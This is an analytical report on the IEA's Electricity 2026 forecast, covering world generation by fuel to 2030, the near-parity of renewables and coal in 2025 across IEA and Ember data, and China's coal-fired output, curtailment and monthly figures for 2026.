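# World electricity supply to 2030 in the IEA's Electricity 2026 report: renewables, coal, gas, nuclear and emissions

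## The report and its figures

*Electricity 2026* is the annual report on the world's electricity systems and markets from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris with 32 member countries. The agency published it on 6 February 2026. It contains forecasts of electricity demand, generation by fuel and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions for the world, six regions and selected countries, along with chapters on grids, prices and reliability. The forecasts cover the five years from 2026 to 2030, up from three years in the previous edition.

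In its launch statement, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026), the IEA made four claims about supply: renewables are overtaking coal, nuclear output has reached a record and will keep rising, gas-fired output will also grow, and the power sector's CO2 emissions will stay roughly flat. One table in the report's annex has the figures needed to check the first three claims, and those figures largely explain the fourth.

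### Forecast and scenario

*Electricity 2026* is a forecast, meaning that it gives what the IEA expects to happen. Its annex has one figure for each source in 2030, with no high or low case. The IEA also publishes scenarios, which show what would happen if certain assumptions held, whether or not the agency expects them to. Its *World Energy Outlook* presents several, including one that starts from net zero emissions in 2050 and works backwards.

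The IEA's forecast rests on assumptions. It uses the International Monetary Fund's January 2026 outlook for economic growth and assumes that industry in the European Union will recover at a moderate pace. The IEA also expected new supplies of liquefied natural gas (LNG, gas cooled so that ships can carry it) to lower prices, which is part of why it forecasts that gas-fired output will rise in China and India.

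The forecast changes when its inputs change. In February 2025 the IEA expected world electricity demand to grow by 4% that year, but by July it had cut the figure to 3.3%. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025) attributes the cut partly to the International Monetary Fund's lower economic outlook amid uncertainty over tariffs. Demand grew by 3.0%, according to preliminary figures.

The LNG assumption fared worse. Wholesale electricity prices began to climb in several regions in March 2026, as a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's LNG supply. The February forecast predates these events. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), published on 23 July, revised the forecast for the near years but stops at 2027, so the February figures for 2030 are still the latest in the series.

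### Generation, demand and capacity

Generation is the electricity that power plants produce, and demand is the electricity that consumers use. For a country or the world, both are usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a billion kilowatt-hours. In 2025 the world generated 32,001 TWh, and demand was 28,199 TWh. The IEA's generation figure is gross, which means it includes the electricity that power plants use to run their own pumps, fans and other equipment. The demand figure excludes that electricity and grid losses, which together make up the difference of about 3,800 TWh, or 12% of generation.

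Generation is forecast to rise by 5,874 TWh from 2025 to 2030, and demand by 5,395 TWh. A percentage calculated from one series will be slightly wrong for the other. As a share of generation, the gap between them narrows slightly, to about 11% in 2030, probably because solar parks and wind farms use much less of their own output than coal plants do.

Capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the most that a plant or a whole fleet can produce at one moment. One gigawatt running at full output for all 8,760 hours of a year would yield 8.76 TWh. No fleet produces that much per gigawatt. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and a gas plant may stand idle whenever something cheaper is available, so equal capacities of solar and nuclear yield very different amounts of electricity.

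The IEA reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in queues for a grid connection. This figure measures congestion and cannot usefully be converted into terawatt-hours. Running at full output all year, 2,500 GW of power plants would generate about two-thirds of the world's electricity. But the queue also includes batteries, which store electricity without producing any, and data centres, which only consume it, and the power plants in it would run for only part of the year.

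World electricity demand grows by an average of 3.6% a year in the forecast, compared with 2.8% over the past decade. That adds about 1,100 TWh each year. Over the five years, the increase is more than twice the European Union's electricity consumption, according to Keisuke Sadamori, the IEA's director of energy markets and security. Buildings account for 49% of the increase. Air conditioning, heat pumps and data centres together make up almost half of that share, so data centres account for well under a quarter of global growth. Industry also contributes heavily, and transport, mostly electric vehicles, accounts for a little more than a tenth. China accounts for close to half of the growth, and emerging economies, including China, for nearly 80%.

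### The world supply table

The table shows world generation by source in TWh. The first three columns of figures come from the IEA's annex, and the change and shares are calculated from them.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 (preliminary) | 2030 (forecast) | Change, 2025–2030 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10,788 | 10,760 | 10,284 | −476 | 33.6% | 27.2% |
| Renewables | 9,858 | 10,734 | 16,059 | +5,325 | 33.5% | 42.4% |
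| Gas | 6,777 | 6,805 | 7,731 | +926 | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| Nuclear | 2,817 | 2,850 | 3,279 | +429 | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Other non-renewables | 866 | 852 | 521 | −331 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Total | 31,106 | 32,001 | 37,875 | +5,874 | 100% | 100% |

Renewables here means hydropower, solar photovoltaic panels (solar PV), wind, bioenergy, geothermal and ocean energy combined. The "other non-renewables" row covers oil, waste and a few minor sources.

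The renewable share of growth depends on whether declines in coal and oil are subtracted from the total. Renewable generation grows by 5,325 TWh, which is 91% of the net increase of 5,874 TWh. On the same basis, gas supplies 16% and nuclear 7%. These shares add up to 114% because they include the generation that replaces falling coal and oil output. Measured against the combined growth of all the sources that grow (6,680 TWh), the shares are 80% for renewables, 14% for gas and 6% for nuclear. Both sets of percentages are correct, and people quote both.

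Renewables and nuclear, which the IEA calls low-emissions sources, add 5,754 TWh, 120 TWh less than the growth in total generation. Gas covers the shortfall and grows by about another 806 TWh, almost exactly matching the 807 TWh that coal, oil and the other fuels lose. Output from everything except renewables and nuclear therefore rises only from 18,417 TWh to 18,536 TWh, with a shift from coal and oil towards gas. This is broadly how supply can grow by 18% while emissions stay roughly flat.

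These figures are world totals and do not show gas plants replacing coal plants one for one. Most of the additional gas-fired output is in the United States, where demand is rising, and in the Middle East, where gas replaces oil. Most of coal's decline is in Europe and the Americas, and gas also declines in Europe.

The low-emissions share of generation rises from 42% to 51%, a figure the IEA rounds to 50% or "around half". Renewables account for all of the rise. Nuclear's share falls slightly because its output grows more slowly than total generation.

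The report says that renewables together are overtaking coal, but that coal is still the largest single source of electricity in 2030 when solar, wind and hydropower are counted separately. Coal produces 10,284 TWh that year, well ahead of gas at 7,731 TWh and solar PV at 15% of supply, or about 5,700 TWh.

Most of the growth in renewable generation is solar. The IEA expects solar PV to add more than 600 TWh a year, and the combined share of solar and wind in total generation to rise from 17% to 27% by 2030. These rounded shares imply that solar and wind supply roughly 4,800 TWh of the 5,325 TWh increase in renewable generation, leaving perhaps 500 TWh for hydropower, bioenergy and other sources. Solar and wind are variable renewables, meaning that their output depends on the weather, so a much larger share of the world's electricity supply will vary with the weather in 2030 than does now.

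Total generation rose by 895 TWh in 2025 and would have to rise by about 1,175 TWh a year to reach the 2030 forecast. Gas generation would have to grow by 185 TWh a year and nuclear by 86 TWh. These increases are far above those of 2025 (28 and 33 TWh) but closer to those of 2024 (146 and 83 TWh). Renewables added 865 TWh in 2024 and 876 TWh in 2025, and would have to add an average of 1,065 TWh a year to meet the forecast.

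Solar hardly has to accelerate for this large step up to happen. It added a record 620 TWh in 2025, and the IEA forecasts roughly the same increase every year. The extra growth has to come mainly from wind, which the IEA expects to grow by around 10% a year, and partly from hydropower. Low wind speeds in Europe and less water for dams there and in Eurasia held back wind and hydropower output in 2025, so some of the improvement may be a return to ordinary weather. The rest depends on how fast developers build wind farms and connect them.

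### Why the 2025 figures keep moving

The IEA labels its 2025 data preliminary. The report came out five weeks after the year ended, before many countries had complete statistics, so some of the 2025 figures are estimates. The IEA revises them in later publications, along with its figures for earlier years. Between July 2025 and February 2026, it raised its figure for renewable output in 2023 from 8,950 to 8,993 TWh and lowered the one for 2024 from 9,871 to 9,858 TWh.

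Revisions of this size hardly matter for a forecast increase of more than 5,000 TWh, but they matter a good deal for any claim about 2025 itself, where only 26 TWh separates coal from renewables. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), another annual report, gives slightly different estimates for 2025. It puts growth in renewables at around 8.5% (8.9% in *Electricity 2026*), the fall in coal-fired output at around 0.5% (0.3%), and the low-emissions share at 43% (42%).

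The demand total has changed much more. In February the IEA put world demand in 2025 at 28,199 TWh. In July, in *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), it raised that figure by about 400 TWh, to 28,600 TWh. Both publications give 3% growth for 2025, so the agency must also have raised its 2024 total, from 27,391 TWh to somewhere near 27,800 TWh. With the earlier 2024 total, growth in 2025 would have been 4.4%. The growth rates of individual countries changed very little. China's rose from 5.1% to 5.2%, a difference of about 9 TWh, and India's rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, a smaller difference in TWh.

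The cause of the increase across the whole series is unconfirmed. *Electricity 2026* attributes differences from previous editions to a narrower definition of demand, which excludes the power sector's own use. That change does not explain the increase, because the IEA had already adopted the definition by July 2025, and its totals then were practically the same as in February 2026 (27,400 TWh for 2024, against 27,391). The increase came after February 2026. Either new national statistics raised the figures for several years at once, or the IEA changed its definition of demand again. In describing the later July report, the IEA says only that it "incorporates updated data for 2025", which is not enough to tell which happened.

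Growth rates can be compared across the two reports, but levels are comparable only within one report. Subtracting July's 28,600 TWh from February's 33,594 TWh for 2030 would give five-year demand growth of about 5,000 TWh instead of about 5,400 TWh. The 400 TWh difference is nearly as large as the increase the IEA forecasts for nuclear power.

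## Renewables draw level with coal in 2025

In 2023 the world's coal plants generated 1,644 TWh more electricity than all renewable sources combined. The gap shrank to 930 TWh in 2024 and, in the IEA's preliminary figures, to 26 TWh in 2025, about 0.2% of coal output. The two totals are now so close that which one is larger depends on the dataset.

### How the gap closed

Almost all of the change in 2025 came from renewables, whose output rose by 876 TWh, or 8.9%. Coal's output fell by 28 TWh, or 0.3%, because 2024 was a leap year and had an extra day of generation. Coal plants averaged 29.5 TWh a day in both years.

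Total coal-fired output was flat in 2025 because a 95 TWh rise in the Americas roughly offset a 101 TWh fall in Asia Pacific. Combined output in the other regions fell slightly. If coal-fired output in the Americas had stayed at its 2024 level and gas plants had made up the difference, renewables would have generated about 70 TWh more than coal over the year.

Solar PV supplied most of the growth in renewables. Its output rose by 620 TWh in 2025, after rising by 450 TWh in 2024, according to the IEA's *Renewables and nuclear keep growing and setting records*, the supply chapter of *Electricity 2026*. Other renewable sources together added only about 256 TWh, down from about 415 TWh the year before. Poor weather for wind and hydropower roughly offset solar's faster growth, so renewables grew by about the same amount in both years.

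Ember, a think tank that promotes clean electricity, publishes its own world dataset, which shows where weather reduced renewable output. Its *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hydropower grew by just 3 TWh worldwide. Output rose by 45 TWh in China and 21 TWh in India, but it fell by 43 TWh in the European Union, 25 TWh in Brazil and 17 TWh in Türkiye. The European decline alone is larger than the IEA's 26 TWh gap between renewables and coal. Wind generation grew by 205 TWh, but two-thirds of that growth was in China.

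Solar generation grew by 636 TWh in 2025, to 2,778 TWh, according to Ember, which reports slightly faster growth than the IEA. Coal is the only other source of electricity that has ever grown by as much in one year, rebounding by 719 TWh in 2021 after the pandemic. China contributed 336 TWh of solar's increase, the United States 85 TWh and the European Union 60 TWh. Developers and households installed 647 GW of panels in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. Many of those panels ran for only part of the year, so they will add to growth again in 2026.

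Renewables' rise to coal's level depended heavily on solar and wind. Fulghum and colleagues find that between 2015 and 2025, coal's share of world generation fell from 38.7% to 33.0%, while the renewable share rose from 23.0% to 33.8%. The solar and wind share rose from 4.5% to 17.3%. This gain of 12.8 percentage points exceeded the total gain for renewables because hydropower, bioenergy and the smaller sources grew more slowly than total generation, and their combined share fell by 2 points. Before 2025, renewables had last been ahead of coal in 1919, when they consisted almost entirely of hydropower and the world used nearly 300 times less electricity.

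### Who puts renewables ahead

Ember's figures show renewables overtaking coal in 2025, by 254 TWh. The IEA's show the two nearly level that year, with renewables overtaking coal in 2026. The Energy Institute, a professional body that took over the long-running annual *Statistical Review of World Energy* from the oil company BP in 2023, agrees with Ember. Its press release *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) describes renewables, including hydropower, as "overtaking coal as the largest source of generation" in 2025.

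| Publication (2026) | Renewables in 2025 | Coal in 2025 | Change in coal output | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, *Electricity 2026* (February) | 10,734 TWh (33.5%) | 10,760 TWh (33.6%) | −0.3% | Coal ahead by 26 TWh |
| IEA, *Global Energy Review 2026* (April) | 34% | 34% | About −0.5% | Near parity, coal still largest |
| Ember, *Global Electricity Review 2026* (April) | 10,730 TWh (33.8%) | 10,476 TWh (33.0%) | −0.6% | Renewables ahead by 254 TWh |
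| Energy Institute, *Statistical Review* (June) | – | – | Small fall | Renewables ahead |
| IEA, *Electricity Mid-Year Update* (July) | 33% | – | – | Near parity |

Ember is a partner in the Energy Institute's review and describes itself as a co-author in Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), so the two are unlikely to be independent counts and should not be weighed as two sources against one. Their figures still differ. The Energy Institute puts growth in world generation in 2025 at about 940 TWh, as Evans and Nam (2026) report in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*, while Ember puts growth in demand at 849 TWh.

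### Why the coal figures differ

Ember's and the IEA's estimates differ by only 4 TWh for renewables but by 284 TWh for coal. Whether renewables overtook coal in 2025 therefore depends on which coal estimate is right.

The IEA and Ember largely agree on the trend in coal-fired output but disagree on its level. Adding back the fall that Ember reports for 2025 gives about 10,540 TWh for 2024, some 250 TWh below the IEA's figure for that year. Because the gap already existed in 2024, it suggests different methods or base data rather than the IEA's early publication date, and later statistics for 2025 will probably not remove it.

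Gaps in Ember's coverage are also unlikely to be the cause. Ember has reported 2025 data for 91 countries, which account for 93% of world demand, and estimates the rest, roughly 2,200 TWh from all sources. To explain the whole difference, its estimates would have to miss coal power equal to about an eighth of total generation in the remaining countries.

A more promising explanation is the distinction between gross and net output. The IEA's generation total is gross, and coal plants commonly use 5% or more of the electricity they generate, so a fully net count would be at least 540 TWh below the IEA's 10,760 TWh. The actual difference is about half that, which would fit a dataset that mixes net figures from some countries with gross figures from others.

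Counting net output cannot explain the whole gap, however, because it can only lower a figure, and Ember's figure for gas is higher than the IEA's. Ember's data give gas a 21.8% share, or about 6,920 TWh, some 115 TWh more than the IEA's. Part of the gap may come from how each organisation assigns electricity to fuels. Steelworks, for example, burn gas from their blast furnaces and coke ovens to generate power. That gas derives from coal, so a statistician could reasonably count it under either fuel.

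The treatment of waste seems to matter little. The IEA counts non-renewable waste with oil in a category of 852 TWh, outside both coal and renewables. Ember's category for other fossil fuels fell by 12 TWh, or 1.4%, which implies a total of roughly the same size. Bioenergy is harder to rule out because it is part of the renewable total, where differences can cancel and probably do to some extent. The IEA puts solar at "around 8%" of generation in 2025, while Ember's 2,778 TWh is close to 9% of its total. Ember must therefore have less of some other renewable source, and the near-perfect agreement between the two on total renewables is partly luck. Solar figures are partly estimates, because much of the world's rooftop output never passes through a utility's meter and statisticians have to estimate it from the number of panels installed.

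### How little it takes to change the order

The IEA's revisions are large enough to change whether coal or renewables ranks first in its data. April's *Global Energy Review 2026* reports a 0.5% fall in coal-fired output. Applying that fall to February's coal figure for 2024 gives 10,734 TWh, exactly the February figure for renewables, so the revision to coal alone closes the gap.

But the same review also lowered its estimate of growth in renewables from 8.9% to around 8.5%. Applied to the February base, that rate gives renewable output of about 10,696 TWh and puts coal ahead again by nearly 40 TWh. Neither result deserves much weight, because a change of a tenth of a percentage point in either growth rate changes output by 10 or 11 TWh, and the IEA gives both April rates as approximate. The IEA also changed its estimate of solar's growth from 620 TWh to "about 600 TWh", a change almost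 as large as the original gap.

The IEA's July update puts renewables at 33% of generation in 2025, down from 34% in the April review. Some of the difference may be rounding. But between the two reports, the IEA also raised its figure for world demand by about 400 TWh. If generation rose by the same amount, a share that rounds to 33% would put renewable output at most 120 TWh above the February figure. Most of the added electricity would then have come from other sources, possibly including coal. So the revisions since February have not clearly moved the IEA towards Ember's position, and "near parity" is a fair description of what its data can support.

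Renewables' lead over coal in Ember's data is more secure. It is 254 TWh, or 2.4% of coal output, so ordinary revisions of a few tens of terawatt-hours would not reverse it. But the two organisations' coal figures differ by 284 TWh, which is more than the lead, so anyone who prefers the IEA's method of counting coal has no reason to accept Ember's date for renewables overtaking coal.

### A group against a single fuel

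The comparison is uneven because it sets half a dozen technologies against one fuel. Coal is still forecast to be the largest single source in 2030, with 27% of generation against about 15% for solar. *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the IEA's summary of its February report, includes both the grouped and the individual rankings. A headline that calls either renewables or coal "the largest source" is misleading unless it says how it groups the others.

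Grouping renewables makes sense for some purposes, because governments set targets for them as a group and all except bioenergy need no fuel. The grouping is less helpful for running a power system, because a hydropower dam can often store its water until the evening, while solar panels generate only in daylight.

Renewables are counted as a group, so it seems fair to group the fuels they compete with too. Coal, gas, oil and other non-renewable fuels produced 58% of the world's electricity in 2025, compared with 34% for renewables. They are still ahead in the forecast for 2030, by 49% to 42%. Renewables and nuclear power together would overtake them in 2030, assuming the shares change at a steady rate between the two years.

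Renewables can overtake coal without coal-fired output falling. Electricity 2026 forecasts that renewables will generate 56% more electricity than coal in 2030, but that coal-fired output will be only 4% lower than in 2025. Emissions depend more on how much electricity coal generates than on whether renewables generate more.

Coal is still far ahead of renewables in Asia Pacific, which produces 82% of the world's coal-fired electricity. Coal generated 8,828 TWh there in 2025, against 5,447 TWh from renewables. In the rest of the world, renewables generated almost three times as much electricity as coal. Ember reports that Asia is now the only region where coal is still ahead. The IEA, which draws its regions differently, also shows coal ahead in Eurasia (Russia, Kazakhstan and their neighbours), by 316 TWh to 286 TWh. It forecasts that renewables will be ahead in both regions in 2030, but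 the margin in Asia Pacific is only 122 TWh, or 1.4%, so a small forecast error could eliminate it.

### Solar passes the other sources one by one

In February the IEA forecast that solar would overtake wind and nuclear by 2026 and hydropower by 2029. In July it again forecast that solar would pass wind in 2026, becoming the second-largest renewable source.

According to the Energy Institute's review, solar had already passed wind in 2025. Ember reports the review's shares of generation as 8.7% for solar, 8.4% for wind and 8.8% for nuclear. Here too the sources differ by a year, but the gap between solar and wind is narrow, as 0.3% of world generation is less than 100 TWh. Solar looks very likely to pass nuclear in 2026, because nuclear plants produced about 2,850 TWh in 2025 and solar output is growing by about 600 TWh a year. Solar had already generated more than nuclear between April and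 September 2025, when days are long in the northern hemisphere, where most of the panels are.

Solar would pass hydropower in 2029, when it would produce roughly 5,100 TWh, about half as much as coal. If solar kept adding 600 TWh a year after 2030 and coal generation stayed flat, solar would become the largest single source in about 2038.

That date depends heavily on how fast solar grows. The IEA expects the annual increase to stay roughly constant, so the growth rate falls from 30% in 2025 to about 12% in 2030. In Ember's data, solar grew by an average of 27% a year over the past decade and never by less than 21%. Five more years of 21% growth would bring solar output to about 7,200 TWh in 2030, compared with about 5,700 TWh in the IEA's forecast. Percentage growth usually slows as a technology gets larger, and solar output is also concentrated around midday, when some grids already have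 more electricity than they can use. Cheaper batteries are beginning to ease this problem. Ember estimates that the batteries installed in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar output to other hours.

### The crossing in 2026

In the *Supply* chapter of its July 2025 update, the IEA wrote that renewables would overtake coal in 2025 or 2026, depending on the weather and the economy. It now expects this to happen in 2026. Its July 2026 press release, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*, describes renewables as "on track" to become the largest source of electricity that year, with growth of more than 8%.

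This forecast is much more secure than any claim about 2025. Growth of 8% would add about 860 TWh to February's figure for renewables and take them to roughly 11,590 TWh. Coal-fired output is also rising in 2026, because expensive gas has pushed some countries back towards coal, but much more slowly. Japan Beyond Coal's *IEA's Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) summarises an IEA forecast that world coal demand for all uses, including steelmaking, will grow by 1.2%. If coal-fired generation grew at the same rate, it would rise by about 130 TWh and finish more than 700 TWh behind renewables. Even if coal repeated its record rebound of 2021, it would finish about 110 TWh behind. Renewables could also grow at half the expected rate and still finish ahead of coal growing by 1.2%.

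Measured data from China, which produces more than half of the world's coal-fired electricity, show a similar trend. Coal supplied 49.7% of the country's electricity in the first half of 2026, or about 2,500 TWh, according to National Energy Administration figures cited in *China's coal-fired power output share falls below 50% for first time* (Xinhua, 2026). The country's wind and solar capacity was 16.8% higher in June than a year earlier. Coal can fall below half of China's output without renewables passing it, since nuclear and gas plants also contribute, but coal's smaller share in its largest market makes a worldwide lead for renewables more likely.

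Ember's *Global Electricity Mid-Year Insights 2025* (2025) shows renewables ahead of coal in the first half of 2025, though half-year figures need some care because the seasons affect hydropower, wind, solar and demand differently. Over the full year, renewables stayed ahead in Ember's data but were level with coal in the IEA's. In full-year data for 2026, the margin should be wide enough that the two organisations' different ways of counting coal no longer affect which source generated more.

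Renewables would have to grow faster than they did in 2025 to reach the 37% of generation that the IEA forecasts for 2027. If generation grows as fast as the IEA expects demand to, that share would be about 12,700 TWh, some 2,000 TWh more than in 2025. At its current pace of growth, solar would supply about 1,200 TWh of the increase. Wind, hydropower and other renewables would have to add around 400 TWh a year, close to their increase in 2024 but well above the 256 TWh they added in 2025. The IEA warns that a stronger-than-expected El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts weather patterns worldwide, could reduce hydropower and wind output, especially in Latin America and Southeast Asia.

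## China: demand grows while coal-fired output stays flat

The global plateau in coal-fired output depends mostly on China, which generates more than half of the world's coal-fired electricity. Coal supplied 55% of China's electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is roughly 5,900 TWh, assuming generation exceeds demand by the same proportion in China as it does worldwide. One percent of that is about 59 TWh, more than twice the global gap between coal-fired and renewable generation that year.

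China's coal-fired output grew by an average of 3.9% a year from 2018 to 2024. The IEA forecasts that it will decline by less than 0.5% a year to 2030, while the country's electricity demand grows by 4.9% a year.

### How coal output can stay flat while demand grows

Coal plants in China meet most of the electricity demand that wind, solar, hydropower and nuclear plants do not. Gas plants could share that role, but they produce only about 3% of the country's electricity. Whether coal-fired output rises or falls therefore depends on whether demand or low-emissions supply grows by more. If demand rises by 500 TWh in a year and low-emissions sources add 400 TWh, coal plants have to generate about 100 TWh more, but if those sources add 600 TWh, coal plants generate about 100 TWh less.

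In 2025 China's low-emissions supply grew by more than demand. Demand rose by 5.1%, or about 460 TWh, to just over 9,500 TWh. Solar output rose by more than 40%, or 360 TWh, wind by about 12%, nuclear by 7.7% and hydropower by 2.8%. Together, low-emissions sources added about 575 TWh, using Ember's estimates for wind and hydropower. Part of the excess over demand growth covered grid losses and power plants' own use, and the rest reduced coal-fired output by about 1%, or 70 TWh.

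The solar figure may be a little high. In April the IEA put China's share of global solar growth at about 55%, or 330 TWh, close to Ember's 336 TWh. Even with the lower figure, low-emissions growth still exceeds demand growth.

Slower demand growth also contributed to the fall in China's coal-fired output in 2025. Demand had risen by 7% in 2024, and coal-fired output rose by 1.3% that year despite rapid growth in solar. If demand had grown by 7% again in 2025, China would have needed about 170 TWh more electricity than it used, and coal-fired output would probably have risen by around 100 TWh. Industry, which uses about 60% of China's electricity, increased its consumption by only 3.7% in 2025, amid trade restrictions and weak domestic demand. A single year's fall is therefore limited evidence that coal-fired output will stay flat until 2030.

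Coal-fired output also fell in India in 2025, the first time in five decades that it had fallen in both countries in the same year. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) attributes China's decline to the expansion of renewables and India's to an early, unusually strong monsoon. The IEA expects only China's decline to continue.

### The forecast to 2030

The IEA expects growth in renewables and nuclear to cover all of China's additional demand to 2030.

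| | Change in 2025 | Forecast average change per year, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | +5.1% | +4.9% |
| Solar PV | +43% | +19% |
| Wind | +12% | +13% |
| Nuclear | +7.7% | +5.9% |
| Gas | About +2% | About +5% |
| Coal | −1.2% | Decline of less than 0.5% |

Solar's growth rate falls by more than half, but the amount it adds each year barely changes. The IEA forecasts an extra 320–360 TWh every year, around 60% of average annual demand growth and more than the rest of the world combined. The IEA's figure of 520 TWh a year for demand growth would put the share at 62–69%. The 60% is probably a share of growth in generation, which is larger.

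Wind growing by 13% a year would add nearly 200 TWh a year on average. Solar and wind together would then add about 540 TWh a year, slightly more than the growth in demand but less than the growth in generation, about 580 TWh. Nuclear, gas and other sources add a few tens of terawatt-hours more than is needed to cover the difference.

Renewables rise from 37% of China's generation in 2025 to nearly 50% in 2030, while coal falls from 55% to 43%. If both shares changed at a steady rate, renewables would overtake coal in 2028 or 2029. Coal's share falls almost entirely because total generation grows. At 4.9% a year, generation would be 27% higher in 2030 than in 2025, and constant coal output would make up 43% of it.

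Because the margin is small, the forecast is sensitive to demand. Demand would rise from 9,500 TWh in 2025 to about 12,070 TWh in 2030 if it grew 4.9% a year, or to about 12,650 TWh if it grew 5.9% a year. The difference is 95 TWh in the first year and compounds to about 585 TWh in 2030. If every other source produced what the IEA forecasts, coal plants would have to supply that difference, plus a little more for grid losses and their own use.

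China's coal-fired output would then be about 8% higher in 2030 than in 2025. The IEA expects coal-fired output worldwide to fall by 476 TWh, which is less than the additional 585 TWh, so one extra percentage point of annual demand growth in China could turn the global decline into an increase. If demand grew by 3.9% a year instead, China would need about 565 TWh less in 2030 than forecast, and its coal-fired output could fall by more than a tenth.

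These are outer estimates. Faster demand growth would let grids use some of the wind and solar power they now waste and might encourage developers to build more, while slower growth would do the opposite.

### New coal plants and shorter running hours

The main objection to the forecast is that China keeps building coal plants. Global Energy Monitor (GEM) tracks the country's coal fleet together with the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). CREA and GEM (2026) find that China commissioned 30 GW of coal capacity in the first half of 2026, 43% more than a year earlier, and retired only 2.7 GW. Construction began on another 25.4 GW. GEM puts the total pipeline at 274 GW, equal to 22% of the operating fleet.

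Coal-fired output can stay flat while the fleet grows if plants run for fewer hours. Global Energy Monitor's figures imply an operating fleet of about 1,245 GW. To produce 5,900 TWh in a year, that fleet has to run for the equivalent of about 4,700 hours at full power, or 54% of the time. If developers completed the whole pipeline, no plants closed and output stayed the same, the average would fall to about 3,900 hours, or 44%.

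Coal plants are already running fewer hours on average. CREA and GEM report lower utilisation in the first half of 2026 even though coal-fired output rose by 3.4%, so capacity grew faster than output.

High coal prices in 2021 caused power shortages, with blackouts and factory shutdowns in many parts of China, and approvals for new coal plants then surged, according to Changemakr Asia's *China’s coal power rebounds as record clean energy goes to waste*. The IEA traces current construction to permits from 2022 and 2023 and expects developers to keep commissioning many new plants through 2027.

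Coal plants also help meet peaks in demand. China's electricity load reached a record 1,508 GW in July 2025, and solar panels cannot meet a peak after sunset. A government plan from April 2025 specifies how far coal plants must be able to reduce their output and how quickly they must be able to change it, so that they can adjust as wind and solar output varies.

So coal output could stay flat despite the building programme, but this is not guaranteed. Plants that run less earn less from selling electricity, and CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run* warns that China's system of support for coal plants could crowd out clean power. Contracts are part of the problem because wholesale buyers normally have to cover 80% of their demand with medium- and long-term contracts, which can leave coal plants with electricity to deliver when wind or solar power is available. The government now allows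 a requirement of 60% in provinces where renewables supply more than 40% of electricity.

### Curtailment and the end of fixed prices

Curtailment of wind and solar power has risen quickly in China. Operators curtail output when the grid cannot carry it or demand is too low. The reported curtailment rate for wind rose from 2.7% in 2023 to 4.1% in 2024 and 5.7% in the first eleven months of 2025. For solar, the rates were 2%, 3.2% and 5.2%. At the 2025 rates, curtailment over a full year would total nearly 140 TWh, about twice the fall in coal-fired generation.

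Global Energy Monitor, which includes unreported curtailment, estimates that China curtailed 360 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 49% from a year earlier. That is about five times what the official 2025 rates would give for half a year, so most of the estimate is curtailment that official statistics do not show. The group concludes that the wasted electricity could have met all of China's demand growth and allowed coal-fired output to fall.

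The second part of that conclusion requires far less than the estimated 360 TWh of wasted electricity, because coal-fired output rose by only about 80 TWh in the period. Even if the estimate were four times too high, the wasted electricity would have matched the increase. It is less clear whether grids could have used it, because much of the surplus probably comes at midday or in provinces far from the large cities. Using it at other times or in other places requires storage or transmission lines.

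China installed 66 GW of batteries and similar storage equipment in 2025, with a capacity of 189 GWh. If fully charged and discharged once a day, this equipment could shift about 69 TWh a year, half of the officially reported curtailment. The country had about 140 GW of storage at the end of 2025, and the government is targeting more than 180 GW by 2027.

China also changed how it pays for new wind and solar power. Projects that started operating before June 2025 could receive a fixed price for their electricity. Later projects compete in auctions for contracts for difference. Under these contracts, the developer sells electricity at the market price, receives a top-up when that price is below an agreed level, and pays money back when it is above. The IEA expects the change to reduce developers' profit margins.

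Developers rushed to finish projects before the deadline, adding 316 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind in 2025, with more than a quarter of the combined total added in May. Additions slowed sharply in early 2026, according to The Coal Hub's *China coal power rises for sixth consecutive month*, although almost any period would look slow compared with the months before the deadline.

This slowdown is a risk to the solar forecast. If one gigawatt of panels in China yields about 1.1 TWh a year, adding 320–360 TWh requires roughly 290–330 GW of new panels annually. Developers would have to match 2025's installations almost every year, without a deadline to speed them up. Lower curtailment could make up part of any shortfall by letting existing panels deliver more of the electricity they can produce.

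### The first ten months of 2026

China's coal-fired output rose in the first half of 2026, contrary to the forecast trend. The IEA attributes the rise to strong electricity demand, weak wind and expensive LNG. CREA and GEM reject the idea that the gas crisis caused a broad return to coal, noting that China's coal production and imports combined fell by 1.4%. Gas produces so little of China's electricity that switching away from it could explain only part of the increase. A 10% cut in gas-fired output over a full year would remove about 30 TWh.

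*China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* (Chu, 2026) also reports that coal supplied 49.7% of output in the same months. This figure is not comparable with the IEA's 55% for 2025. Coal-fired output rose by 3.4%, so total generation would have had to grow by 14% in a year for coal's share to fall from 55% to 49.7%. The two figures must use different definitions, and the seasons may account for some of the gap. If the Chinese figures are consistent over time, coal's share could fall while its output rose because total generation grew faster.

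The trend reversed in the summer. *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) estimates that coal-fired output fell by 3.3% in the third quarter, contributing to a drop in the country's emissions. Solar, wind and nuclear output grew by 110 TWh, more than twice the growth in demand, and curtailment fell.

Official monthly figures also show a decline. The table combines the September release from the National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局), *2026年9月份能源生产情况* (2026), with a report of its October data in the newspaper 每日经济新闻, *国家统计局：10月份规上工业发电量7940亿千瓦时 同比下降2.1%* (2026). The figures cover only larger producers, so they exclude most rooftop solar. Thermal output comes mostly from coal but includes gas and biomass.

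| Change from a year earlier | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | −0.8% | −1.2% | −2.1% |
| Thermal | −4.3% | −1.4% | −7.3% |
| Hydropower | Increase | −18.1% | −18.9% |
| Nuclear | +9.4% | +21.5% | +17.5% |
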